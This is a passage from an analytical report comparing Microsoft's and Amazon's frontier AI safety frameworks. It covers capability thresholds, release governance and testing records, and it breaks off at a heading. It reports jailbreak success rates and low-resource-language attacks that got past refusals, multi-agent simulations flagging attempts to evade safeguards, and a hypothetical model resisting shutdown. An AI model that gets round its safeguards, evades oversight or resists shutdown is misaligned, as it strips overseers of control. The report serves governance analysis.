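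This is a convincing argument for the rules on shutdown and concealment, and anyone worried about Microsoft's power should want those rules too, because a regulator can't restrain Microsoft's use of an AI that Microsoft itself can't restrain. But making the AI controllable doesn't limit Microsoft's power. Whoever first learns to control a very powerful AI will have less need to share it than before, and fewer people will be able to insist that they do. The argument is therefore a good reason to work on control now, but it gives little reason to postpone deciding who should have that control.

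The Pro-Human AI Declaration from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has separate principles on keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power. It also demands accountability from people who wield technological power. Suleyman's essay is almost entirely about keeping humans in charge. He says that Microsoft can't do this alone and that "accountability and oversight are to be welcomed", but he doesn't propose a body that could overrule the company.

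Nadella has said more than Suleyman about sharing control of AI. In his September statement, he wanted countries, industries and universities to help govern frontier AI, not just a few companies. He also wanted open and closed models to survive, and every business to control its own knowledge and choice of models. This would spread control among many more people than if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made all the decisions.

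It would also suit Microsoft very well, as Huxiu points out. A bank that uses agents from several labs needs software to identify them, restrict their access, record what they do and switch them off, and Microsoft wants to sell that software. The bank could then switch from one lab's model to another's whenever it liked, but would find it much harder to replace Microsoft.

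## How Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework works

Suleyman pledged to stop work on AI that might escape human control, but he set no threshold for stopping. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025 and revised a year later, sets thresholds for some other dangers.

The current version tracks five capabilities:

- **Weapons:** giving significant help to someone who wants to develop and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
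- **Offensive cyber operations:** giving significant help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example on a power grid.
- **Advanced autonomy:** completing expert-level tasks alone, including AI research.
- **Loss of control:** undermining human control until people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting people's behaviour or beliefs at scale.

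None of the five covers the power of the company that owns the model. Microsoft has written thresholds for weapons, cyber operations and autonomy. It has none yet for loss of control or manipulation, and is still researching how to test for them before release and how much risk to accept. Loss of control is the danger Suleyman talks about most, but the framework doesn't supply the threshold missing from his pledge.

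### What brings a model into scope

MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced on 15 October 2026, is a good example to follow through the process. According to 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active, or used for any one token. Microsoft had just finished pre-training it, the long first phase in which a model learns from text.

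Microsoft screens any model that falls under the frontier-model requirements of laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model is risky enough for its strictest rules above 10²⁵ operations. The amount of text behind MAI-Base-2 isn't in the announcement. If it was the same as for its predecessor, 33.55 trillion tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 80 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

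so MAI-Base-2 would be in scope.

It is less clear whether the earlier MAI-Thinking-1 crosses the European threshold. Microsoft AI's technical paper *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports 34.7 billion active parameters, which works out to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the threshold, but it excludes reinforcement learning, the later phase that rewards a model for good answers. Microsoft used up to 4,864 chips at once for that phase, which could have pushed the total over the threshold.

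Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) had a much higher threshold of 10²⁶ pre-training operations, about six times the estimate for MAI-Base-2. But it also covered any model that teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, or that Microsoft thought might have them. MAI-Base-2 would surely have qualified under this broader rule, since Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft dropped that rule when it tied the framework's scope to the law.

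A legal test is easier for outsiders to check than Microsoft's expectations, and the European threshold covers smaller models than the old trigger did. But a legal test is also less flexible. Suleyman said MAI-Base-2 needed a quarter of the computing that OpenAI's model did, and if training keeps getting more efficient, a very capable model could eventually fall below a threshold measured in operations. The framework's scope would also shrink if legislators repealed or weakened the laws, even if Microsoft left its text unchanged.

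### The one-third rule for fine-tuning

Microsoft also screens models it substantially fine-tunes, whether the base model is its own or another company's. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning counts as substantial if it takes more than a third of the computing that went into the base model.

The base model for MAI-Thinking-1 took 7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the threshold is a third of that, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴. Microsoft would have to train the whole model on another 11 trillion tokens to reach it. If another company made the base model and its training compute is unknown, Microsoft uses a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach that after 5.6 trillion tokens of further training. An ordinary project that fine-tunes such a model on a billion tokens takes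 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/5,500 of the threshold.

The rule therefore covers something close to retraining a model and very little of what people normally call fine-tuning. That is reasonable for general ability, most of which comes from pre-training. But a developer can change a model's behaviour with far less training, and a few thousand examples may be enough to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

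The rule is also looser when Microsoft knows how much computing OpenAI's model took. If MAI-Base-2, Microsoft's largest known model, took a quarter as much, the limit of a third of OpenAI's figure would be 1.33 times the computing used to pre-train MAI-Base-2. Microsoft could then fine-tune OpenAI's model with more computing than it used to pre-train MAI-Base-2, and this rule still wouldn't require a screening. The limit would be far lower if Microsoft didn't know OpenAI's figure.

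Microsoft has a stricter rule for models that have already been through its deeper assessment. Any significant fine-tuning of these models that might affect a tracked capability requires a new assessment, even if it uses much less than a third of the computing used for the original model. Neither rule covers a hosted model that Microsoft doesn't fine-tune.

### Screening on general benchmarks

Microsoft first tests a model's general abilities rather than its skill with weapons or hacking. It measures general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, software engineering, and autonomy, including planning and tool use. A model that can't plan or do mathematics is unlikely to be much help in designing a virus, so these simpler tests can rule out most models before the more demanding tests begin.

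Microsoft runs the screening during and after pre-training, after the later training phases, and before release. It repeats the screening at least every six months because better tools and further training can make a released model more capable.

A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70% on it. In Microsoft AI's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, so that benchmark would no longer qualify. The harder SWE-Bench Pro still would, because the best score on it was 58.6%. The rule stops Microsoft from using benchmarks that are too easy to show differences between strong models, but it also means Microsoft has to keep finding new ones and can't easily compare results over several years.

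A model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets the deeper assessment. The 2025 version defined this as performing significantly better than the best existing models in one of the general abilities, or better in most of them. Under that definition, a company a few months behind its rivals might never have had to do a deeper assessment, even once its models were dangerous in absolute terms. Microsoft removed the definition in 2026 without replacing it, so it now has to judge for itself what counts as frontier.

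If Suleyman is right about MAI-Base-2, a finished model built on it should reach this stage. He said Microsoft had privately compared it with OpenAI's models, using technical information Microsoft has about them. The partnership therefore helps Microsoft judge where the frontier is, which is at least as useful for competing with OpenAI as it is for safety.

### The deeper assessment

At this stage testers measure the dangerous abilities directly. They have to try hard to draw these abilities out, since a model can fail a test only because it lacks the right tools. To find out whether a model could attack a power company, they might train it on hacking exercises, give it scanning software and let several copies divide the work. They also have to allow for what a real attacker could afford. If they spend $20,000 on a test and a criminal gang could spend $1 million, they need to estimate what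 the model could do with the larger budget.

The testers record their methods, their assumptions and any doubts about whether the tests are valid. Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve outside experts, who sometimes test the model directly and sometimes only review Microsoft's tests.

Microsoft counts only the help its model adds to the tools people already have, including models that anyone can download. If a free model already explains how to make a toxin, a second model that does the same adds little. This makes sense for a single release, because a poisoner could use the free model if Microsoft held its own back. But every new free model raises the baseline, so an ability rated high this year could be rated medium next year, even though the world has become more dangerous.

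### From low to critical

Microsoft rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each capability that has thresholds. These are its two upper levels:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Meaningful help to a PhD-level expert with a new threat, or to someone with a general science education with a known one | Meaningful help to an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or much lower barriers for an unskilled person with a known one |
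| Cyber operations | Meaningful help to an attacker of low to medium skill with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Meaningful help to an unskilled attacker in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new and effective strategies for well-funded experts against hardened targets |
| Advanced autonomy | Several days' worth of general work done alone, with recovery from complicated errors, or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level | Full automation of AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost, greatly speeding it up |

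Microsoft describes these thresholds in words rather than numbers because the science of testing is young and models differ. As a result, two honest assessors can disagree. In a hypothetical test, 40 science graduates try to plan the production of a known pathogen, and half of them may use the model. If 12 of those 20 produce a workable plan, compared with 9 of the 20 without the model, one assessor could call the difference meaningful and another could put it down to chance.

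The levels for autonomy are more concrete, but they leave a gap between medium and high. A medium model can do software tasks that would take a person a few hours, and needs help when something complicated goes wrong. A high one can do several days' work. A model that reliably completes one full day's work fits neither description. Its rating matters because Microsoft can release a medium model under its ordinary rules.

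### Safeguards and the second rating

A high or critical rating means more review, security and safeguards before release. For a high rating, Microsoft requires security that would stop most cybercrime groups and insiders. It encrypts the weights, limits which staff can access them, and hires or assigns people to test the defenses by trying to steal them. This level of security isn't designed to stop intelligence agencies.

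Microsoft acknowledges that the security required for critical models still needs work. It will probably include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one byte per parameter, MAI-Base-2 would fill 2.8 terabytes. A thief would need 32 days to copy it over a link that carried one megabyte per second, and someone would have a good chance of noticing in that time.

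The safety measures include training the model to refuse, watching for abuse, telling customers about its limits, and releasing it first to a small group of trusted users. Microsoft then rates the model again and can go ahead only if every rating is low or medium.

Refusals are a weak way to reach a medium rating. Microsoft AI tried about 9,500 jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers, on MAI-Thinking-1 and three competitors. The most sophisticated kind, which adapts to the model's replies, succeeded about 27% of the time against MAI-Thinking-1, close to the rates for Anthropic's two models and lower than GPT-5.4's 32%. The prompts covered many kinds of harm, not just weapons. But if a model could help a student build a weapon, refusals that fail against about a quarter of the most sophisticated jailbreaks could hardly justify that rating by themselves.

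Microsoft also has a commercial reason to keep refusals rare. Microsoft AI says in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) that its models "must not refuse legitimate requests under the guise of safety", and that it treats needless refusals and unsafe answers as defects in the same training process, weighted by how much harm could result. This is a sound way to train a helpful model, but it also means that the safeguard competes directly with something customers want.

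Autonomy is even harder to mitigate. Customers pay for a coding agent because it can work for days without help, and that ability makes it high-risk under the thresholds. Approval steps or a restricted release might bring the rating back to medium, but they would remove much of the product's value.

### The release decision

Staff send both sets of ratings to the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates, with a recommendation to release the model. Staff have to argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation make a secure release possible. The executives decide whether to approve the recommendation, and they also have to judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to discover everything the model can do.

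If Microsoft finds a risk that it can't reduce enough, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. This promise isn't limited to capabilities for which the framework sets thresholds, so it could apply to a model that seemed likely to escape control. But without an agreed threshold for that risk, the staff who noticed the problem would have to persuade executives that the risk was too great.

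The framework also requires no separate approval for using a model inside Microsoft before its release. A model that could automate AI research would be most useful inside the company, where it could help build its own successor. The screening during training, the security rules and the promise to pause all apply at that stage, but the executives formally decide only when Microsoft wants to deploy the model.

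### What Microsoft changed in February 2026

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Weapons, cyber operations, autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the released model's risk profile |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
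| Publication of revisions | "Where appropriate" | Within 30 days, if the revision is material |

Microsoft says in its change log that it updated the framework after the EU completed a code of practice for AI developers and California and New York passed their laws. It says the new interval between reviews aligns with "regulatory obligations" and the new rule for deeper assessments aligns with "emerging industry standards". The regulators thus got Microsoft to track two more dangers and publish changes promptly, but matching outside rules also let it do some things less often.

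The end of the six-monthly assessments is probably the biggest loss. Suppose Microsoft releases a model in January and a hacker publishes software in August that makes the model far better at breaking into networks. Under the old rule, Microsoft would have reassessed the model by July and again by the following January, even if nobody had noticed the software. Now somebody has to recognise a material change before Microsoft must reassess the model. The general screening still happens every six months, but it may miss an improvement specific to hacking.

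Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". That is odd, given that the company dropped a regular test. Perhaps no model had yet needed a deeper assessment, in which case Microsoft had nothing to repeat and the change made no practical difference.

### The record so far

MAI-Thinking-1 best shows how Microsoft has applied the framework, because so much about the model is public. Microsoft offered it to selected customers in June 2026 and released a public preview in August. Microsoft AI's model card gives no rating for any tracked capability and refers readers to the technical paper for safety information. The paper gives no rating either, and describes structured tests of dangerous capabilities as "out of scope for this release". A deeper assessment consists of those tests, so Microsoft appears to have released the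 model without one.

Microsoft may still have followed its own rules, because MAI-Thinking-1 may have fallen below the legal thresholds or shown no frontier capabilities in the screening. Microsoft AI wrote that the model "does not lead the field". It scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, while Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 58.6%, so a criminal who wanted help with code already had a better free option. Microsoft's decision to skip the deeper assessment was probably reasonable, but it could have explained that decision in a sentence.

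Microsoft also had people try to talk the model into breaking 25 policies in more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting five to ten turns. Outside testers and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, discovered that the model answered requests in Yoruba, Burmese or Khmer that it refused in English. Microsoft AI then trained it on attacks in those languages and closed much of the gap. Across the problems Microsoft AI treated as most urgent, attacks succeeded about 22% less often after the fixes.

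This work shows how easily someone can get a forbidden answer, whereas the framework's ratings depend on how dangerous the answer would be. How often a model refuses to discuss nerve gas doesn't show how much useful knowledge it has about it. The internal testers also didn't test how agents use tools. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model's entry in the Foundry catalogue, warns that Microsoft hasn't evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted material without human oversight or other controls. The same entry promotes the model for editing files, running tests and recovering from mistakes.

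The Transparency Report's case study of MAI-Thinking-1 lists harmful content, cyber misuse and the risks of agents as the main concerns, again without a rating. In a longer case study of two image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, Microsoft calls the risk of MAI-Image-2 "low". That conclusion covers violent or sexual pictures and child safety, and Microsoft reached it under its general rules for AI rather than the framework.

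Microsoft's newer models will be a harder test of the framework. Besides MAI-Base-2, it announced seven models in November 2026, including MAI Code 2 for its GitHub Copilot coding assistant and MAI Cyber 2 Flash for security work, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026). A model that finds security flaws for defenders to fix may also find them for attackers, so a cyber rating is particularly useful to customers and the public.

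### Who can overrule the executives

Microsoft doesn't name the executive officers in the framework. The most likely candidates are Brad Smith, its president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, who lead the Responsible AI Council, a group of senior managers that holds quarterly oversight meetings. As with Suleyman's pledge, Nadella and the board would presumably have the final say. Delegates may also decide on a release, and Microsoft sets no minimum rank for them, so the decision might never reach any of these people.

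Nobody outside that chain has a veto. Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, reviews every change to the framework before Microsoft adopts it, but the framework gives her no separate right to block a model. The AI Red Team works independently of the product teams, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), but it can only report its findings. Microsoft doesn't say what happens if the assessors think a model is too dangerous but the executives want to release it.

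Internal audit and the board provide some oversight, mainly after decisions are made. Auditors can check whether staff ran the screening on time, kept records and got the right approval, so they would catch an executive who skipped a step. They are much less likely to catch one who followed every step but accepted a medium rating that should have been high, because spotting the error would take expertise in biology or hacking. Leaders of the responsible AI programme regularly brief the board's environmental, social and public policy committee. Its directors can ask hard questions, but they don't approve each model, and they answer to shareholders who would usually benefit from a release.

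Employees may be a better check than either. An engineer who knows that a test was rushed can report it anonymously, and Microsoft promises to protect employees who report concerns from retaliation. It also updated its whistleblower policy in the past year to cover concerns about AI. But these reports go to Microsoft itself, and may reach the managers who approved the release.

Outside evaluators see more than the public does. In the year the Transparency Report covers, Microsoft worked with ten firms that do general AI testing and eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. Microsoft chooses most of these testers and isn't bound by their conclusions.

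Everyone else depends on what Microsoft publishes. Microsoft promises to share each model's capabilities, evaluations and risk classification, except for details it decides are commercially sensitive or could help an attacker. For MAI-Thinking-1, it published the number of chips in the training cluster and the success rate of each type of jailbreak, but readers can't tell whether it considered the model out of scope, screened it and found nothing remarkable, or gave it an unpublished rating.

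## How Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework works

Amazon has published much more than Microsoft about how its own models perform on tests of dangerous abilities. But its February 2025 safety framework is simpler than Microsoft's and has no category for an AI that escapes human control.

### Three thresholds

Amazon applies the framework to "frontier models developed by Amazon", which covers Nova but not Claude or any other model that Amazon hosts but didn't make. Amazon doesn't define "frontier" by computing power or ability, so it decides for itself which of its models count.

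There is one threshold for each of three dangers:

- **Weapons:** the model can give a non-expert interactive, expert-level instruction that enables them to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Offensive cyber operations:** the model can help a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, to find new and valuable vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
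- **Automated AI research:** the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the creation and release of frontier models that pose a severe risk, for example by speeding up work on weapons.

For weapons and cyber operations, only "material uplift" counts, meaning help beyond what people can already get from published research or existing tools.

The weapons threshold is high. If a model got a biology student through the hardest steps of growing a virus, but the student still couldn't turn it into a weapon, the model would stay below the threshold. A model that helped an experienced virologist make a known virus deadlier would also stay below it, because the threshold covers only help to non-experts. Microsoft counts help to experts too. Its four levels let it react to a model that is getting close, while Amazon's framework requires no extra safeguards until a model crosses the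 threshold.

Amazon has no threshold for models that copy themselves to new computers and keep running. Some other developers have one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks. A Nova model that resisted being shut down would cross one of Amazon's thresholds only if it could also build weapons, hack or do AI research at the required level.

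### From test to release

Amazon tests models during training and before release. If one turns out to be dangerous, the process runs like this:

1. Testers look for the most the model can do, in what Amazon calls a maximal capability evaluation. They use automated benchmarks, experts who attack the model, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't.
2. If the model crosses a threshold, the testers report it to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel.
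3. Senior leaders review and approve a plan for safeguards.
4. Testers check whether the safeguards work.
5. Senior leaders decide whether to release the model.
6. Amazon publishes information about the evaluation in connection with the launch.

The safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and answers. Amazon also encrypts the weights and requires staff who work with them to log in with a hardware security token. It promises to retest a released model before any major update that could make it meaningfully more capable, but sets no regular interval for retesting.

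The senior vice-president who receives the report is now probably Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's artificial general intelligence unit (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). He is also responsible for getting models to customers, so he has a reason to want a quick release. The chief security officer has less reason to want this, but can't veto a release under the framework. Amazon doesn't say who belongs to "senior leadership", and it doesn't give its board any part in the decision.

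If the safeguards aren't good enough, Amazon promises not to deploy the model until it has better ones. Microsoft promises to pause development as well, and in Seoul both companies agreed not to develop a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk tolerable. Under Amazon's framework, a team could keep training a model too dangerous to release, and other employees could keep using it.

### Automated research and Amazon's own advantage

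Internal use matters most when the work is AI research, because each model could help build a better successor, and people could understand less of the work each time. Amazon accepts that automating research could help solve important problems, but it says it worries that faster research would also lead sooner to models that are good at hacking or designing weapons.

The threshold requires full automation. If an AI did 90% of the work of Amazon's researchers almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the team could work about ten times as fast, but the model would still be below the threshold.

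Amazon introduces all three thresholds as abilities that could cause significant harm "if misused". The wording of the research threshold doesn't mention a malicious user, so it could apply no matter who ran the research. But the safeguards it triggers are meant to stop customers from drawing out the ability after release and thieves from taking the weights. They don't restrict Amazon, which could build a fully automated researcher, keep it private and use it to overtake every other lab without breaking its framework. The harms that the framework addresses don't include the power this would give Amazon over its competitors.

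### The weapons tests

Amazon has published evaluations of two models under the framework, both written by its own staff. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) covers what was then Amazon's most capable model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covers a newer reasoning model. The table compares both models with the older Nova Pro.

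| Test | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | The same for chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Correct an error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | Find mistakes in laboratory procedures, without multiple choice | 11% | 23% | 24% |
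| Virology Capabilities Test | Solve problems in difficult virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, with guidance | Break into practice systems | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

The virology scores are the most worrying. Expert virologists average 22.1% on that test even with internet access, so both newer models outperformed the experts at working out on paper why an experiment had failed. A non-expert would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to use the answers.

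Amazon brought in an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, to judge the danger from weapons. For Nova Premier, the firm selected 120 prompts about synthetic biology, microbiology and ways of delivering a pathogen, and three experts scored each response. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

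Nemesys, which called its analysis limited and exploratory, concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. A middle rating would have been useful for a result like this. Because the framework has only one threshold for this risk, Amazon could treat the model as safe.

The study of Nova 2.0 Lite was much larger, with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys found that the model was below the overall threshold but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring of those topics, though it didn't strictly have to. This is the best evidence that the testing affects what Amazon releases. However, Krishna and colleagues don't report how large the improvement was or whether anyone repeated the test with the new filters.

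### The hacking tests

Cybench has 40 challenges in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Nova Premier solved one alone and three with step-by-step guidance, the same as Nova Pro. Nova 2.0 Lite solved four alone and six with guidance, and most of its improvement came on the easy challenges.

These scores may understate what Nova Premier could do. In one challenge, it worked out how to attack a program through a malicious data file, but Amazon's content filters blocked it before it wrote the attack. Krishna and colleagues also suggest that the model left several other attacks unfinished because of its safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. If they are right, they measured the model's abilities and safeguards together, although the framework calls for finding the limits of its abilities first. An attacker who got around the safeguards could do more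 than the scores suggest. It is also quite possible that the model wasn't good enough to finish those attacks.

Amazon's security staff also tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that no security software would detect, and to find flaws in old versions of open-source programs. They mainly reported that its guardrails held. Testers ran Nova 2.0 Lite on Hack The Box, an online training ground for hackers, where it worked alone, with extra information, and as a person's assistant. They saw a marginal improvement in attacks on cloud systems. Amazon names no outside reviewer for the hacking tests of either model.

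### The research tests

Amazon tested its models' ability to do AI research with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks. In one task, the AI has to repair a language model after someone has damaged the part that turns tokens into numbers. Nova Premier worked out much of the damaged model's structure from error messages, but the version it submitted failed in the final scoring. Nova 2.0 Lite copied in parts from a smaller model, but they didn't fit.

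METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the records of both models' attempts. It found that each of Nova Premier's solutions to six tasks either didn't work or was much worse than the reference solution. It judged both models below the research threshold, and results like these give little reason to doubt that judgment.

Nova Premier did less well in 100 simulations where several copies of the model worked together or competed. Other AI models checked for unsafe tool use and attempts to get around safeguards. They flagged behaviour in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the cases and reported that none crossed a critical threshold. But the research threshold is about whether a model can replace researchers, so a model could behave very badly in these simulations without coming near it.

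METR relied mostly on material Amazon gave it. For Nova Premier, it recommended repeating some tests with the safeguards switched off. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon also gave METR information that put an upper limit on the time between the model's first internal use and its release. This addressed a danger the framework neglects, which is that a model doing research inside Amazon for a year could cause harm long before any release decision.

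Amazon concluded that both models were safe to release and wrote that its outside reviewers agreed. That overstates METR's published statement on Nova 2.0 Lite, which covers only automated research. METR had also given Amazon feedback on the framework, so it was judging models against rules it had helped improve.

Amazon released Nova 2.0 Lite to customers on 2 December 2025, according to AIAL's *Amazon Nova 2*, eight weeks before the model's full evaluation came out. Amazon uses a customised version of the model in Nova Act, an agent that operates websites, and treats the evaluation results as a guide to that version's safety.

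### Ergo, and a framework without an update

In the evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon promised safety reports on later Nova models as they became generally available, but none seems to have followed. By July 2026, Amazon was winding down most of the Nova line, including Premier, to concentrate on a single frontier model (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*).

That model is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December with open weights, so anyone can download it. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026). It scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, slightly above the 71.2% scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Amazon's own test of very long tasks, it scored only 20.5%, compared with 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.2. Ergo is therefore probably a long way from replacing Amazon's researchers.

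Open weights make several of Amazon's safeguards useless. Amazon used filters and monitoring to deal with Nova 2.0 Lite's radiological answers, but a person who runs Ergo on their own machines can leave out the filters, and Amazon can't monitor their use or take the model back. Encrypting the weights doesn't help once they are public. The remaining safeguards are the choice of training data, the model's refusals, and whatever resistance it has to harmful fine-tuning. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has encouraged users to "fine-tune it, modify it".

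Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, did better than Ergo on several of the tests that Amazon published, so Ergo may still add little danger. But those tests measure general skill, not capabilities related to weapons or hacking. The framework requires Amazon to evaluate a frontier model before deployment and publish information about its safety in connection with the launch. It isn't clear whether Amazon has published such an evaluation for Ergo.

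Amazon doesn't appear to have revised the framework either, although it promised to revisit it at least once a year. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (November 2025) still referred readers to the February version, and *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's list of published frameworks, showed no update for Amazon in December 2025. The text is now partly out of date, because it presents the company's AGI lab in San Francisco as a source of safety research and Amazon has since shut the lab.

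Microsoft revised its framework partly because of new laws, including California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it sets up a way to report serious incidents, as FPF's *California's SB 53* explains. Amazon doesn't seem to have published a separate document for SB 53.

It may not have to, because the law applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 50 billion active parameters would have to train on about 333 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, roughly ten times what Microsoft used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1's base model. Amazon could build quite capable models and stay below the threshold.

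### What Amazon's leaders have said

Amazon's leaders have said little in public about superintelligence, and apparently nothing about whether the company's stakes in AI labs give it too much power. Amazon has no equivalent of Suleyman's essay or his promise to stop.

In September 2026, while other companies were discussing a slowdown, an Amazon spokesperson said that models should be released when they are ready and safe, and warned of risks if this didn't "happen collectively". Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) notes that Amazon did not ask for a slowdown. Moore's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) reports that two months later Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said that safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI. People still need a way to stop a system when its design fails, even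 though a well-designed system is better than one that needs constant emergency stops.

Amazon comes closest to discussing power when it promotes Ergo. It says customers have told it that open weights put them in control of their AI. A company with enough hardware does have that control, because it can run Ergo without Amazon's permission and keep it if Amazon changes its prices. But at one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 14 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost at least $350,000. Many customers will rent the chips instead, quite possibly from AWS.

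Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has also used influence that doesn't depend on a contract. Nashville Herald's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models* reported in June 2026 that he had raised security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models with senior Trump administration officials before the government restricted those models. Amazon competes with Anthropic, so his warning could have helped Amazon's own models. But Amazon also owns a large part of Anthropic and earns money from selling Claude, so it had a lot to lose from the restrictions. That makes it more likely that his concern was sincere.

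## Who checks the partner models that Microsoft and Amazon host

Suppose an insurance company wants an AI agent to help settle claims. It could rent an OpenAI model on Azure or Claude on Amazon Bedrock, signing up and paying through the cloud company in either case. But the cloud company's safety framework normally covers neither model. The lab that made the model tests it for dangerous abilities, while the cloud company mostly sets rules for the insurer.

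| Rules | OpenAI model on Azure | Claude on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's safety framework | OpenAI's applies | Anthropic's applies |
| The hyperscaler's safety framework | Applies only if Microsoft substantially fine-tunes the model | Doesn't apply |
| Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Terms of use | Microsoft's | Amazon's and Anthropic's |

### What the lab checks and what the host checks

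A lab's framework applies wherever the customer buys the model, because the lab does its tests before release. Refusals trained into the model also still work on Azure or Bedrock. But someone has to run filters and account reviews on the customer's traffic. Amazon normally keeps model developers from seeing what Bedrock customers type, which protects their secrets but also means that Anthropic depends on Amazon to notice if a customer spends three weeks asking Claude about nerve agents.

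In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) voluntarily promised to have outside experts test, before release, any highly capable model it trained itself. For OpenAI's models on Azure, it promised only to refer customers to any test results OpenAI made available. This division of labour is sensible because OpenAI knows its own models best, but it doesn't give customers a second opinion. Microsoft's more recent testing agreements with the American and British governments also cover its own frontier models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate agreements.

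Suleyman described the draft Humanist AI Code to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models made by Microsoft. Its glossary excludes other companies' models even if Microsoft "uses or hosts them", in Hennis's paraphrase. The Code therefore doesn't cover partner models inside Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot. Once Microsoft has trained its models on the Code, Copilot could answer one request with a model that follows it and the next with a model that was never meant to. Hennis suggests that buyers ask which family of models is behind each feature. In Copilot, though, the answer can change from one task to the next.

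Microsoft's general rules for AI, its Responsible AI Standard, do cover what it builds with partner models. Microsoft recently rewrote the Standard to cover developing AI and deploying it in separate chapters. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day. It also supported more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", about two a day. At that rate most of the reviews can't be very deep, although a small change to a feature may not need a deep one. The reviews also cover how a product behaves, not the dangerous abilities of the model underneath.

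A host can add its own protections to a model it didn't make. In 2023, Microsoft turned on its content filters by default for the copies of Llama 2, Meta's free model, that ran on its platform. But Microsoft hasn't promised to give other companies' models the tests it promises for its own.

### What the customer has to accept

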